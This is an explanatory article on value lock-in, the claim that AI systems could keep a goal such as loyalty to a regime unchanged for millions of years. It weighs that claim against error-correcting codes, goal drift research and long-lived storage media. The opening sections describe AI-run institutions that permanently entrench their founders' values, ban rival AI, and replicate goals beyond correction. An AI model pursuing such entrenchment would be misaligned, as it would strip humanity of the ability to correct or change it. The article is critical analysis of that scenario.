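# Precedents for preserving information unchanged over very long timescales

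## What is the argument about AI-held goals, and what would a precedent have to show?

Preserving information over very long timescales is a practical problem in engineering, archiving and the copying of books, and a research subject in biology, where some genes have barely changed in a billion years. In the 2020s it also became a question about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers argue that an advanced AI system could keep a goal, such as loyalty to a particular regime, unchanged for millions of years. No such system exists, and no human institution has lasted nearly that long, so weighing the claim requires looking at other things that have lasted and asking how closely they resemble a goal.

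*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In the paper, value lock-in means that the values of powerful actors narrow to a much smaller set of possibilities and are very unlikely ever to leave it. A locked-in civilisation's values could still change within that set.

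### From a stored goal to a lasting institution

The argument begins with how digital records are stored. A digital record is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1 with nothing in between, so a copy can match the original exactly, unlike a photocopy of a photocopy. Present-day AI models are also stored as bits. Training sets a model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it behaves, and a machine can copy the file of weights like any other file.

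Finnveden and colleagues think that storing minds would let people preserve far more detailed goals than writing could. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about dilemmas raised by new technology, because they did not write down enough. Later generations could put new questions to a stored mind, which might be an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed awkward cases at length with an institution's founders. The goals they list include democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, and always doing what some chosen group of people would have wanted.

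Error correction keeps the record exact by storing more symbols or copies than the message needs, so that a machine can detect and repair damage. In the simplest version, the machine stores each bit several times and uses the majority value. The chance that random damage flips the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Finnveden later estimated that five petabytes of regularly serviced storage could keep one petabyte intact for a billion years. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one copy does not make an error in another more likely. A meteor hitting the computer would violate this assumption by damaging many copies at once, and no error-correcting code inside the computer could repair that damage.

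An institution can protect information from meteors, earthquakes and technicians' mistakes by keeping many copies far apart and replacing any lost copy from the others. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

A record can't carry out a goal, even if it is perfectly safe, so the last step is to have AI systems do it. Institutions have always had to delegate to people, who also want survival, status and sex. If AI systems did every essential job and were aligned, meaning that their makers had got them to pursue the intended goal, the institution would no longer depend on people with other plans. Nobody yet knows how to align AI systems reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment, because the systems need not be smarter than humans, their values need only be close to the founders', and a dominant institution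 could ban rival AI, which would let it use slow and wasteful safety methods. Their argument depends on that dominance, and they suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

### Feasibility, and a gap the authors admit

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could not later change, or that the drawbacks of stability may outweigh its benefits. By "feasible" they mean that well-resourced actors could reasonably be expected to develop the technology if they wanted it, which is a stronger claim than that the technology is conceivable.

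They regard the preservation of information and the defence against outside disruption as solid, but are less sure that AI systems would take on the intended goal and keep it. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they lack arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation content to stagnate could give up growth and new technology to avoid any change in its values. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years if it meets no alien civilisation.

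The argument's weak point is goal drift, which exact storage does not prevent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, define it as the tendency of AI agents "to deviate from an original objective". Error correction guarantees that the machine stores data and executes its program correctly, but a program can process new information correctly and still end up with different aims. An AI system at work in the world will constantly meet new information, because it has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb. If its goal sat in a separate file, such as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, learning need not change it, and protecting the file would largely preserve the goal. Human values seem instead to be spread through many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that the same may be true of AI. Most goals also refer to other things the system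 knows about, so if its understanding of "democracy" shifts, its goal of preserving democracy shifts too.

Research on today's models treats drift as separate from damage to the record. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) study drift while a finished model is running. The weights stay fixed, so corrupted storage cannot cause any drift they measure. To counter drift, Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting AI systems, testing them and having them vote, and they judge it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. The argument depends more on that judgement than on error correction.

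The argument grew out of *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which the physicist Riedel drafted while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, used the point about error correction to support a series of essays on AI, but called the discussion of lock-in one of the series' weak points and admitted to being "far from confident" in it. The philosopher William MacAskill restated the case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describing an AI that enforces a constitution, with copies of its weights stored in several places and the original reloaded to check later versions. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not bring stable values, since firms and nations outlive their members and change anyway, and software, which never dies, "consistently rots".

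States and ruling parties are the obvious precedents, but their record is poor. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and the Aztec empire about a century. Finnveden and colleagues attribute such failures to invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion, and argue that a worldwide institution run by AI could escape all of these. MacAskill adds that past upheaval need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in a slot. They may be right, but explaining why regimes failed doesn't show that one could last, and removing one cause of failure may leave others that are sufficient. Finnveden and colleagues themselves cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer without ageing. Positive evidence that anything can last has to come from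 things other than regimes, and those only partly resemble a goal.

### Medium, symbols, meaning, motivation

For any goal to last, four things must last: the medium, the symbols, the meaning and the motivation. A will in a solicitor's safe, for example, is carried out only if the paper survives and the words on it stay the same. The people who open it must also understand those words as the person who made the will did, and somebody must be motivated to hand over the money accordingly.

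They can fail separately. Henry Hand, an Englishman, made a will on 6 May 1946 and died the following year. He left the residue of his estate to his three children for life, and then to any of their children who reached 21 (Ashfords, *High Court upholds adopted grandchildren's right to inherit under 1946 will*, 2017). His son Kenneth had two children, both adopted. Under an Act of 1926, adopted children did not count as "children" in a will (UK Human Rights Blog, *Convention's prohibition on discrimination may apply to pre-Human Rights Act wills*, 2017). In 2017 the High Court found that continuing to apply that rule would breach the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights, so it read the law differently, and the adopted grandchildren inherited Kenneth's share (Law Journals, *Hand v George*, 2017). The court could not ask Hand which reading he would have preferred.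 The medium and the symbols had lasted 70 years unaltered, and the court still meant to give effect to the will, but "children" now included two people whom the law of 1946 left out.

Motivation can go while everything else holds. An executor may read a will quite correctly and keep the money.

Archivists draw most of the same distinctions. In the Council on Library and Information Resources volume *The State of Digital Preservation* (2002), Kenneth Thibodeau described every digital object as three objects. The physical object is the signs inscribed on a medium, the logical object is what software recognises and processes, and the conceptual object is what a person recognises, such as a contract or a map. Thibodeau gave his own paper as an example. Saved as a Word file and as a PDF, it becomes two very different strings of bytes, but both print the same document. This is the reverse of Hand's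 will, because the symbols change while the meaning stays the same. An archivist's job is mostly done once a reader can understand the document. Preserving a goal also requires that its holders stay motivated to act on it, because otherwise only a record of the goal survives.

In an AI system, the hardware is the medium, and the symbols are the weights and any text that states the goal. Meaning is how the system applies the goal to a particular case, and motivation is whether it then acts on that. The proposal has an advantage over a will such as Hand's, which was stored without its readers, and the readers who eventually mattered had different laws. Finnveden and colleagues would store the reader with the goal. The stored mind's understanding and disposition to act are both written in bits, so error correction would seem to cover them too. How far it does depends on what the reader must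 learn after it leaves storage. A copy started from the original file to settle a dispute ten thousand years later must first be briefed on how the world has changed, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that the briefing could itself introduce drift.

### One survivor, or a rate of survival

A single surviving case proves that survival is possible, no matter how many others were lost, but only for what actually lasted. For example, a sharp inscription in a language nobody can read shows that carvings in stone can last, but not that their meaning can.

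Estimating how often things survive requires counting the ones that were lost as well as the ones that lasted. Judging from the survivors alone is called survivorship bias. Someone who opened the solicitor's safe today would find that every will inside had survived, and would learn nothing about the wills lost to fire, damp and careless clerks. Losses are hard to count because lost things often leave no trace.

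Finnveden and colleagues argue that it is feasible to build an institution that would pursue its values "with high probability" for at least millions of years. They leave open whether anyone will try, but they hold that a serious attempt would probably work. One lucky survivor among thousands of attempts would not support that claim, because it would show only that success is possible.

The numbers involved are severe. Suppose the risk of failure is the same every year, and call it $h$. The chance of lasting $T$ years is then about $e^{-hT}$, and for even odds of lasting a million years $h$ has to be below about 0.7 in a million. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters carry a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilisation for good. Held constant for a million years, that risk alone would leave a 37% chance of coming through.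 (They expect an AI civilisation to do much better, because it could run on energy that does not depend on sunlight and would not catch diseases.)

A record with a 1 in 1,000 risk of loss each year would last 3,000 years about 5% of the time, so a single precedent of that age is only modest evidence that the risk is lower. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of lasting a million years is $e^{-1000}$, which is effectively zero. A thousand such 3,000-year records without a loss would be much better evidence, and would lower the plausible yearly risk to about one in a million, but only if their failures would have been independent and nobody had picked them because they survived.

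Advocates of the lock-in argument have a reason to reject the assumption that the risk of loss is constant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to become more stable. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where an institution uses ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. If that is right, a precedent's age by itself is a poor guide, and it matters more whether its risk of loss fell as it grew older and whether anyone was repairing it.

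## How can a message outlast every part that stores it?

To repair a damaged record, you need some way to work out what it used to hold. A librarian who finds a hole in a page needs a second copy of the book, or enough of the surrounding sentence to guess the missing word. An error-correcting code adds extra symbols that a machine can use to repair the message. The machine can then write the repaired message onto new hardware and scrap the old, and can keep doing this after every original part is gone.

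Much of the theory concerns messages sent by wire or radio, but storage poses the same problem. As MacKay (2003) explains in a textbook on information theory, writing a file to disk and reading it back later sends the file through time instead of space. Anything that flips a bit in between counts as noise.

### Votes and parity checks

The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. MacKay encodes the seven-bit message 0010110 this way, as 21 bits, and supposes that noise flips three of them. One flip lands alone in the second group of three, turning 000 into 001, and the vote restores the 0. The other two both land in the fifth group, turning 111 into 010, and the vote returns a 0 where the message had a 1. If each bit flips with probability $p$, independently of the others, a vote goes wrong with probability

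$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

When one bit in ten flips, a majority vote over three copies gets 2.8% of bits wrong. When one in a thousand flips, the error rate is only three in a million, so voting works best on hardware that is already fairly good. Bad hardware needs many more copies. MacKay wants a disk drive that can handle a gigabyte a day for ten years without an error, which requires a failure rate of about $10^{-15}$ per bit. If the raw drive flips one bit in ten, reaching that rate by majority vote takes about 60 copies of every bit.

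Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, described a more efficient way to correct errors. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built two computers with a total of 8,900 relays (electromechanical switches), and two or three relays failed each day. The machines could detect these failures, but nobody was there to fix them at night and at weekends, so the computation often stopped. Hamming wanted the machines to correct the errors themselves.

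The building block is the parity check, an extra bit chosen so that a group of positions contains an even number of 1s. A single flip anywhere in the group makes the count of 1s odd, so the error can be detected but not located. Hamming overlapped several checks so that the pattern of failed checks gives the error's location.

In the seven-position version, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the message and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the checks. Check A covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check B covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check C covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. These groups come from writing each position's number in binary. For example, 5 is 101, or 4 + 1, so position 5 belongs to C and A.

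The message 1100 puts 1, 1 and 0 in positions 3, 5 and 7. That is already an even number of 1s, so check A puts a 0 in position 1. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold a single 1, so check B puts a 1 in position 2. Positions 5, 6 and 7 also hold a single 1, so check C puts a 1 in position 4. Now suppose the bit in position 5 flips in storage.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
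| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checks A and C now each find one 1 in their groups and fail, while check B finds two and passes. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, in the order C, B, A, gives 101, which is binary for 5, so the machine flips position 5 back.

Three checks have eight possible outcomes, exactly enough to indicate either no error or a single error in any of seven positions, including the check positions. The code uses seven bits to store a four-bit message, which is 75% extra, compared with 200% extra for threefold repetition.

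The code can't correct two errors in the same block. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, the checks give 011, or 3, so the machine flips position 3, which was correct. The result, 0101010, is a valid block that stands for the wrong message, 0010. Hamming added an eighth position that checks all the others, so the machine can detect a double error but not fix it. Longer blocks need proportionally fewer checks (four are enough for a block of 15), but they are more likely to contain two errors.

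### How much redundancy is enough

All this suggests that near-perfect reliability must cost ever more redundancy. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that it need not, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Every noisy channel has a capacity, and at any rate below that capacity some code makes the chance of error as small as anyone likes. Above the capacity, no code can. For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability $p$, the capacity in bits of message per symbol is

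$$C = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.01$, $H(p)$ is about 0.081 and the capacity is about 0.919, so in principle under 9% extra symbols are enough. The capacity is below 0.99, even though 99% of the symbols arrive correctly, because the receiver doesn't know which ones are correct. Shannon points out that when noise flips half of all symbols, half still arrive correctly, but the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin for each symbol.

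$H(p)$ is the minimum fraction of a block that must be used for checks to locate the errors. At this rate, a block of 10,000 symbols will have about 100 flips, which can be arranged in roughly $2^{808}$ ways. Hamming's three checks could distinguish $2^3$ cases, so distinguishing $2^{808}$ takes at least 808 checks, about 8% of the block. The bad disk drive that flips one bit in ten has a capacity of 0.53, so in principle fewer than two symbols per bit can replace MacKay's 60.

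These savings require long blocks and good codes. Shannon proved that such codes exist by averaging over codes chosen at random, but he called using the proof to build one "generally impractical". Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern codes come close to the limit.

For storage there is a catch, because $p$ is the total chance of a flip between writing and reading, and it rises with the wait. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, calculated the effect for a memory element that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in each cycle. The chance that it still holds the right value after $s$ cycles is

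$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\varepsilon)^s,$$

which sinks towards one half. By then the contents are no better than a coin toss, and the capacity is zero. Encoding a message well and then leaving it alone only postpones this. The remedy is audit and repair, in which a machine corrects the errors while they are still few and writes the clean message back, which returns $p$ to zero.

### Computing with unreliable parts

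Repair is a computation, and the circuits that count the votes can make mistakes too. An AI system also has to compute with its weights, so protecting them in storage is not enough.

Von Neumann first considered giving three identical machines the same data and taking the majority of their answers. If each is wrong with probability $\eta$ and the part that takes the vote fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the final answer is wrong with probability

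$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

However small $\eta$ becomes, the chance of a wrong answer can't fall below $\varepsilon$, the chance that the last part to handle it fails. Voting at every step can keep errors from accumulating, but each step triples the number of parts needed. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about $3^{160}$ parts, which von Neumann observed is more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

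The better design, which von Neumann called multiplexing, replaces every wire with a large bundle of wires. A bundle signals "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on, "no" if at most 7% are, and a malfunction if the share is in between. No single part can spoil an answer, but each operation leaves some more wires in the wrong state, so a restoring stage follows it. In its simplest form, this stage shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and takes the majority of each group. If the restoring parts work perfectly, a bundle with 7% of its wires wrong comes out with 1.4% wrong, by the formula for the repetition code.

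This design cannot work if its parts fail more than about 1.07% of the time, however large the bundles. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting 200,000 times a second and failing once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, or $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations, it would need bundles of about 14,000 wires, which was hopeless with the technology of 1952. But adding about 1,150 wires to each bundle makes a malfunction ten times rarer. A billion years is about a trillion times as long as eight hours, so running that long between errors would only double the bundles, to about 28,000 wires.

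Finnveden and colleagues rely on the general form of this result. In a computation of $w$ operations, each operation's probability of failure must be well below $1/w$. That probability falls exponentially as hardware is added, so the hardware needed grows only in proportion to $\log w$.

Storage alone can require even fewer parts. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, credits Taylor's *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) with a memory whose number of unreliable parts grows only in proportion to the number of bits it holds. A later design increased the storage time so that it grows exponentially with the memory's size. According to Gács, $n$ unreliable cells can't keep even one bit for longer than a time exponential in $n$. So no finite memory of this kind lasts forever, but the limit rises very quickly as the memory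 grows.

Von Neumann's scheme assumes that wires never fail, but they do, and longer wires fail more often. Gács therefore looked for a machine that could rebuild its own repair system, using a row of identical cells that communicate only with their neighbours. Simple voting, in which each cell copies the majority of itself and its two neighbours, isn't enough. It corrects a lone wrong cell, but two adjacent wrong cells stay wrong because two of the three values each one compares are wrong. Gács proved that a more elaborate arrangement works, in which cells form blocks, blocks form larger blocks, and the rules keep restoring this structure as errors damage it.

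### A petabyte for a billion years

Finnveden estimates that five petabytes of storage could preserve one petabyte of data for a billion years, using only majority voting to correct errors. The estimate starts from an error rate Finnveden found on a programmers' forum, $3.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per byte per month for RAM, a computer's working memory. Dividing by eight bits per byte and about 30 days per month gives $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ flips per bit per day. The computer stores $N$ copies of each bit and once a day resets them all to the majority value. A billion years is $3.65 \times 10^{11}$ days, and a petabyte is $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits.

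With one copy there is nothing to vote on. The chance that a bit never flips is $e^{-5.5}$, or about 0.4%. (Some bits flip twice and end up right by luck, so about half would be correct at the end, as in random data.)

With three copies, a vote fails only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance of failure is $3 \times (1.5 \times 10^{-11})^2$. With five copies, three must flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose those three, so the chance is $10 \times (1.5 \times 10^{-11})^3$.

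| Copies of each bit | Chance of failure per bit per day | Chance per bit over a billion years | Expected failures in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ | 99.6% | nearly every bit |
| 3 | $6.8 \times 10^{-22}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | about 2 million |
| 5 | $3.4 \times 10^{-32}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-20}$ | about 0.0001 |

So with five copies the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without a single wrong bit. Finnveden's arithmetic is right.

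The message survives mainly because it is repaired daily. Without repair, each stored bit would have about a 50.001% chance of being correct after a billion years, and by Shannon's formula even a perfect code would then need some 4.5 billion symbols for every bit of the message. With daily repair, repeating each bit five times is enough, and even that is far more than an ideal code would need. On an average day about 120,000 of the petabyte's bits would flip, and an ideal code could locate them all with less than a megabyte of check data.

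The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate of bit flips, which comes from a forum post about RAM, a weak basis for a billion-year forecast. If flips were ten times as common, the risk with five copies would rise a thousandfold, to about 9%. Seven copies would then reduce it to less than one in a billion. The voting circuits could also err, and Finnveden acknowledges that protecting them might require somewhat more than five copies.

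To guard against local accidents as well, Finnveden spreads the record over five sites. Each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, about one loss every three years, and staff replace a lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is $0.001^5$, or $10^{-15}$, and the chance that this never happens in a billion years is 99.96%. With five copies of each bit at each site, every bit is stored 25 times.

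This figure depends heavily on how fast the staff replace lost copies. If replacing a copy took a week, losing all five within the same week would be enough to destroy the message, and its chance of survival would drop from 99.96% to about 42%. Adding a sixth site would raise it again to over 99%.

A civilisation that stored everything this way would use 96% of its storage capacity for spare copies. Finnveden grants that this would probably be a big handicap in competition with other civilisations. Protecting only a few crucial files this way, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take up little of that capacity.

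### When copies fail together

Multiplying $0.001$ by itself five times is legitimate only if the sites fail independently. A common-cause failure, a single event or flaw that damages many copies at once, breaks that rule. Suppose that on any given day there is a probability $q$ of an event that corrupts most of the copies everywhere. Write $r_N$ for the daily chance that independent errors defeat the whole system when it has $N$ copies. The chance of surviving $T$ days is then about

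$$e^{-(q + r_N)T}.$$

Adding copies shrinks $r_N$ towards zero but does not change $q$. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion years, $qT$ must be below 0.01005, so $q$ must be below $0.01005 / (3.65 \times 10^{11})$, or about $2.75 \times 10^{-14}$ per day, however many copies there are. This limit allows an average of one such event every 100 billion years. The chance of survival falls to 90% if the average is one every ten billion years, and to 37% if it is one every billion years.

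A horizon of a million years is less demanding, and for 99% survival it allows one event every 100 million years. But nobody could establish such a low rate by experience. A system facing a 5% risk every year would still have an 8% chance of getting through its first 50 years unharmed, so half a century without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the annual risk is as low as one in 100 million.

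Gács's proof allows some dependence between errors, such as those in neighbouring places. It requires only that, for any set of $k$ places, the probability of errors in all of them is at most $p^k$, as it would be if each place failed independently with probability $p$. A common cause that strikes every place with probability $q$ violates this condition, because $p^k$ shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows while $q$ stays the same.

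Natural disasters may not be the worst of these threats. Finnveden and colleagues note that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years. It did most of its worldwide damage by filling the air with dust, which they say would matter little to an institution that did not depend on sunlight. They are less sure about cybersecurity, and suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide trouble only where power is highly centralised. The repair system is also a common cause of failure, because if the same program compares and overwrites copies at every site, a bug in it or an intruder who controls it can corrupt them all in a day.

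They answer that large failures are rare and tend to be noticeable, since somebody feels the earthquake or the system stops working. Noticing them helps because people who know which copies are damaged need only one good copy, while a majority vote needs most copies to be intact. The failures that matter most are therefore those that damage every copy and those that nobody notices until the repair system has spread them.

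Reducing $q$ takes different kinds of copies rather than more of the same kind. The copies need hardware and software from separate designs and sites too far apart for one event to reach them all, and some must be impossible to alter over any network. Random errors are so easy to control that the system has room for these measures. With seven copies of each bit instead of five, the computer could repair the petabyte once a year instead of once a day, and random flips would still have less than a one-in-a-million chance of damaging it in a billion years. People would then have months to catch a bad update before it reached the last site. How low $q$ could go depends on software, security and politics, and can't be worked out from coding theory.

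### What else a code needs

The symbols must be discrete. A stored 1 that has weakened a little is still nearer to 1 than to 0, so a machine can restore it to full strength. If every value between 0 and 1 were meaningful, the machine could not distinguish a weakened 1 from a deliberate 0.97. Finnveden and colleagues don't expect this requirement to be an obstacle, because almost all AI systems already run on discrete numbers and a digital machine can imitate an analogue one as precisely as needed.

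The hardware must also stay within the conditions the calculation assumes. Von Neumann treated each part's error rate as constant, regardless of its age or history, and called this "an unrealistic assumption". Parts wear out, and those from the same factory may wear out together. Finnveden's scheme depends on someone replacing them in time and on a billion years of electricity, so it requires a working civilisation. The lock-in argument already assumes one, so this isn't an extra requirement there, but it means the code can't be what keeps the civilisation going.

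A code protects a wrong message just as well as a right one. Once the double error in Hamming's block has turned 1100 into 0010, every check passes, and the code then protects 0010 from further damage. An intruder can do the same deliberately by encoding a new message correctly and letting the repair system copy it to every site. And if training had given an AI system a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, 25-fold storage would preserve that goal.

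## How long can a record last if nobody looks after it?

Storing a petabyte for a billion years, as Finnveden describes, would require staff, electricity and new parts throughout. A record that needed none of these could outlast the institution that made it. How long it lasted would depend on how well the medium kept its marks, and it would be useful only if someone who found it could still read them.

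### Heat and the energy barrier

A bit is stored as one of two physical arrangements, such as the two directions in which a grain of metal can be magnetised. Switching it takes energy, because every arrangement between the two states has more energy than either of them. This extra energy, called the energy barrier, keeps the bit in place. Heat can still flip it, because the atoms in any warm object jostle at random and occasionally push the bit over the barrier.

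A typical jolt has an energy of about $kT$, where $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero and $k$ is a constant of nature (Boltzmann's). The chance that one jolt crosses a barrier of height $E$ is about $e^{-E/kT}$. If the atoms make $f_0$ attempts a second, the average wait before the bit flips is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{f_0}\, e^{E/kT}.$$

The bit half-life, the time after which the bit has a 50% chance of having flipped, is about $0.69\,\tau$.

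This is the Arrhenius law, which chemists also use for the speed of reactions. de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, used it to calculate what a million-year record would need. They assumed a billion attempts a second, which is typical of magnetic particles, and an error-correcting code that can repair a fraction $\alpha$ of the bits, one in 100,000. For the record to stay repairable for a time $t$, the barrier must satisfy

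$$\frac{E}{kT} > \ln\!\left(\frac{t f_0}{\alpha}\right).$$

| Time the record must last | Barrier needed, in units of $kT$ | Bit half-life this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 69,000 years |
| 1,000 years | 56 | 69 million years |
| 1 million years | 63 | 69 billion years |
| 1 billion years | 70 | 69 trillion years |

The barrier grows with the logarithm of the storage time, so making a record last a thousand times longer always adds $\ln 1000$, or about 7 units. At room temperature, 70 units is 1.8 electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy of one photon of red light. de Vries and colleagues say that today's technology can easily provide such barriers, although ordinary magnetic storage falls short.

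The half-lives in the table are so long because the code tolerates so few errors. A code that could repair one wrong bit in a hundred need not add much redundancy, and it would let the same medium last a thousand times longer. Warmth shortens a medium's life. A medium whose barrier is just high enough for it to last a million years at 27 °C would last only about 3,000 years at 57 °C.

### Ageing a record in an oven

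Engineers can't test a medium for a million years, so they heat it and use the same law to calculate how long it would last at room temperature. De Vries and colleagues calculated that a sample surviving an hour at 188 °C, or a year at 107 °C, should last a million years at room temperature.

One proposed medium consists of tungsten marks sealed inside silicon nitride, a tough ceramic. Researchers baked a sample with lines about 100 nanometres wide for an hour at 200 °C and saw no damage under an electron microscope. Another hour-long test at 575 °C also left no visible damage. Taken literally, the 575 °C result guarantees a life of $9 \times 10^{29}$ years, which the researchers call "highly unlikely".

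The samples failed in ways the formula doesn't cover. Four hours at 650 °C cracked the ceramic covering and let in oxygen, and whiskers of tungsten oxide grew out of the surface. At 1,100 °C, a temperature that hot spots in a house fire can reach, the covering peeled away and the lines were gone. The formula as de Vries and colleagues used it also assumes a single barrier, whereas some materials decay through a series of smaller steps and could fail much sooner. The researchers suspect that erosion, fracture and vandalism, none of which an oven can speed up, matter more than the slow movement of tungsten atoms.

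### Microsoft's glass plates

Microsoft's Project Silica stores far more data, in glass plates 12 cm square and 2 mm thick. The team published its main results in *Nature* in February 2026. A laser focuses pulses lasting femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) on points inside the glass. Each pulse alters a tiny spot, called a voxel, and leaves the glass around it intact.

The team uses a different writing method for each of two kinds of glass. The first is borosilicate, which Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes as the material of kitchen cookware and oven doors. One pulse changes how fast light travels through a spot in the glass, called a voxel. The pulse has one of four energies, so a voxel can hold two bits, and about 8% of that capacity goes to error correction. A plate has 258 layers of voxels and holds 2.02 terabytes.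 The better-known figure of 4.84 terabytes is for fused silica, a purer and more expensive glass, in which the pulses leave elongated voids and the direction of each void encodes the data. *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), a post on a blog about digital storage, gives a writing speed of 18.4 megabits a second for one beam in borosilicate. Filling a plate at that speed would take about ten days, or just under three with the team's four-beam version.

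Reading the data requires a microscope that turns slight delays in the light into differences in brightness. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft's Project Silica write-once storage could store terabytes of data*, the camera photographs each borosilicate layer at two depths because neighbouring layers blur into one another. A neural network then estimates which symbol each voxel holds, and an error-correcting code corrects the wrong estimates. The Project Silica team wrote one dataset onto three plates, read it back 37 times over several months, and recovered all of it each time.

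To estimate the lifetime, the researchers heated borosilicate samples to between 440 and 500 °C and measured how strongly the written pattern scattered light. The scattering weakened as the marks faded. From the rates of fading at different temperatures, they calculated an energy barrier of 3.28 eV and a lifetime of more than 10,000 years at 290 °C. A short test can support this estimate because, with that barrier, about an hour at 500 °C does as much damage as 10,000 years at 290 °C.

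Extending the same calculation down to 20 °C gives about $10^{31}$ years, which is no more believable than de Vries and colleagues' figure. The calculation assumes that the process that fades the marks in a furnace is also the main one at room temperature. Suppose another kind of decay had a barrier of only 1 eV and ran a thousand times slower than the main one at 500 °C. The furnace test would not detect it, but at 20 °C it would be by far the faster of the two and would cut the lifetime to about five billion years. That is still far longer than the claimed 10,000 years, so the claim has a huge margin against heat, but the $10^{31}$-year figure means very little.

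However, something other than heat may destroy a plate. Nature Asia's *Engineering* (2026), a press release on the paper, notes that the estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. The ageing test also covered only the marks in borosilicate, so it does not directly support a 10,000-year lifetime for the denser fused-silica plates.

Microsoft has finished the research and has announced no product. In *Project Silica*, a talk at the Library of Congress, the project's director, Black (2026), dated the work from 2017 to 2025 and described the route to a product as "gated only by the laser". The post *Microsoft's Project Silica* predicts commercial failure because the archive market is too small to bring down the price of the lasers. Archival tape earned about $0.5 billion in 2021, compared with $28 billion for hard disks. The same post praises the glass for surviving "benign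 neglect", a phrase also attributed to Black by Dumé (2026) in *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years*.

### DNA without a living cell

DNA is the usual alternative for long-term storage. It is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, so it is a string of discrete symbols. Living things preserve their genes by copying them, but nothing repairs the DNA in a dead bone, so its chain gradually breaks.

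*The half-life of DNA in bone* (2012) measured the breakage in 158 dated bones of the moa, an extinct bird of New Zealand. At an average burial temperature of 13.1 °C, each link in the chain had a chance of about $5.5 \times 10^{-6}$ of breaking in a year. The chance that a stretch of $L$ bases is still in one piece after $t$ years is then

$$e^{-5.5 \times 10^{-6}\, L\, t}.$$

The often-quoted half-life of 521 years is for the 242-base stretch of DNA in the study. A single link has a half-life of about 126,000 years, but a stretch breaks when any of its links does, so long stretches break much sooner than short ones. After 100,000 years in such a bone, only about one 50-base stretch in a trillion would be whole. However, the bones varied a lot, and age explained only 39% of the variation in how much DNA remained.

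Cold greatly slows the breakage of DNA. In *A 2-million-year-old ecosystem in Greenland uncovered by environmental DNA*, Kjær, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) describe the oldest DNA sequenced up to then, which they recovered from frozen sediment in the far north of Greenland. The previous record came from a mammoth's tooth a little over a million years old. They calculated that two million years at the site's average of −17 °C does as much damage as 2,700 years at 10 °C. The DNA probably also lasted because it stuck to mineral grains, which seem to shield it from enzymes that break it down.

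The researchers recovered a vast number of DNA fragments. Their calculation suggested that pieces averaging 50 bases could have survived, and they identified poplars, hares and mastodons by matching the fragments to genomes already in databases. Plants with no close match there were hard or impossible to identify. An unfamiliar message in the same condition would have been far harder to reassemble, because there would have been no reference copy to match it against.

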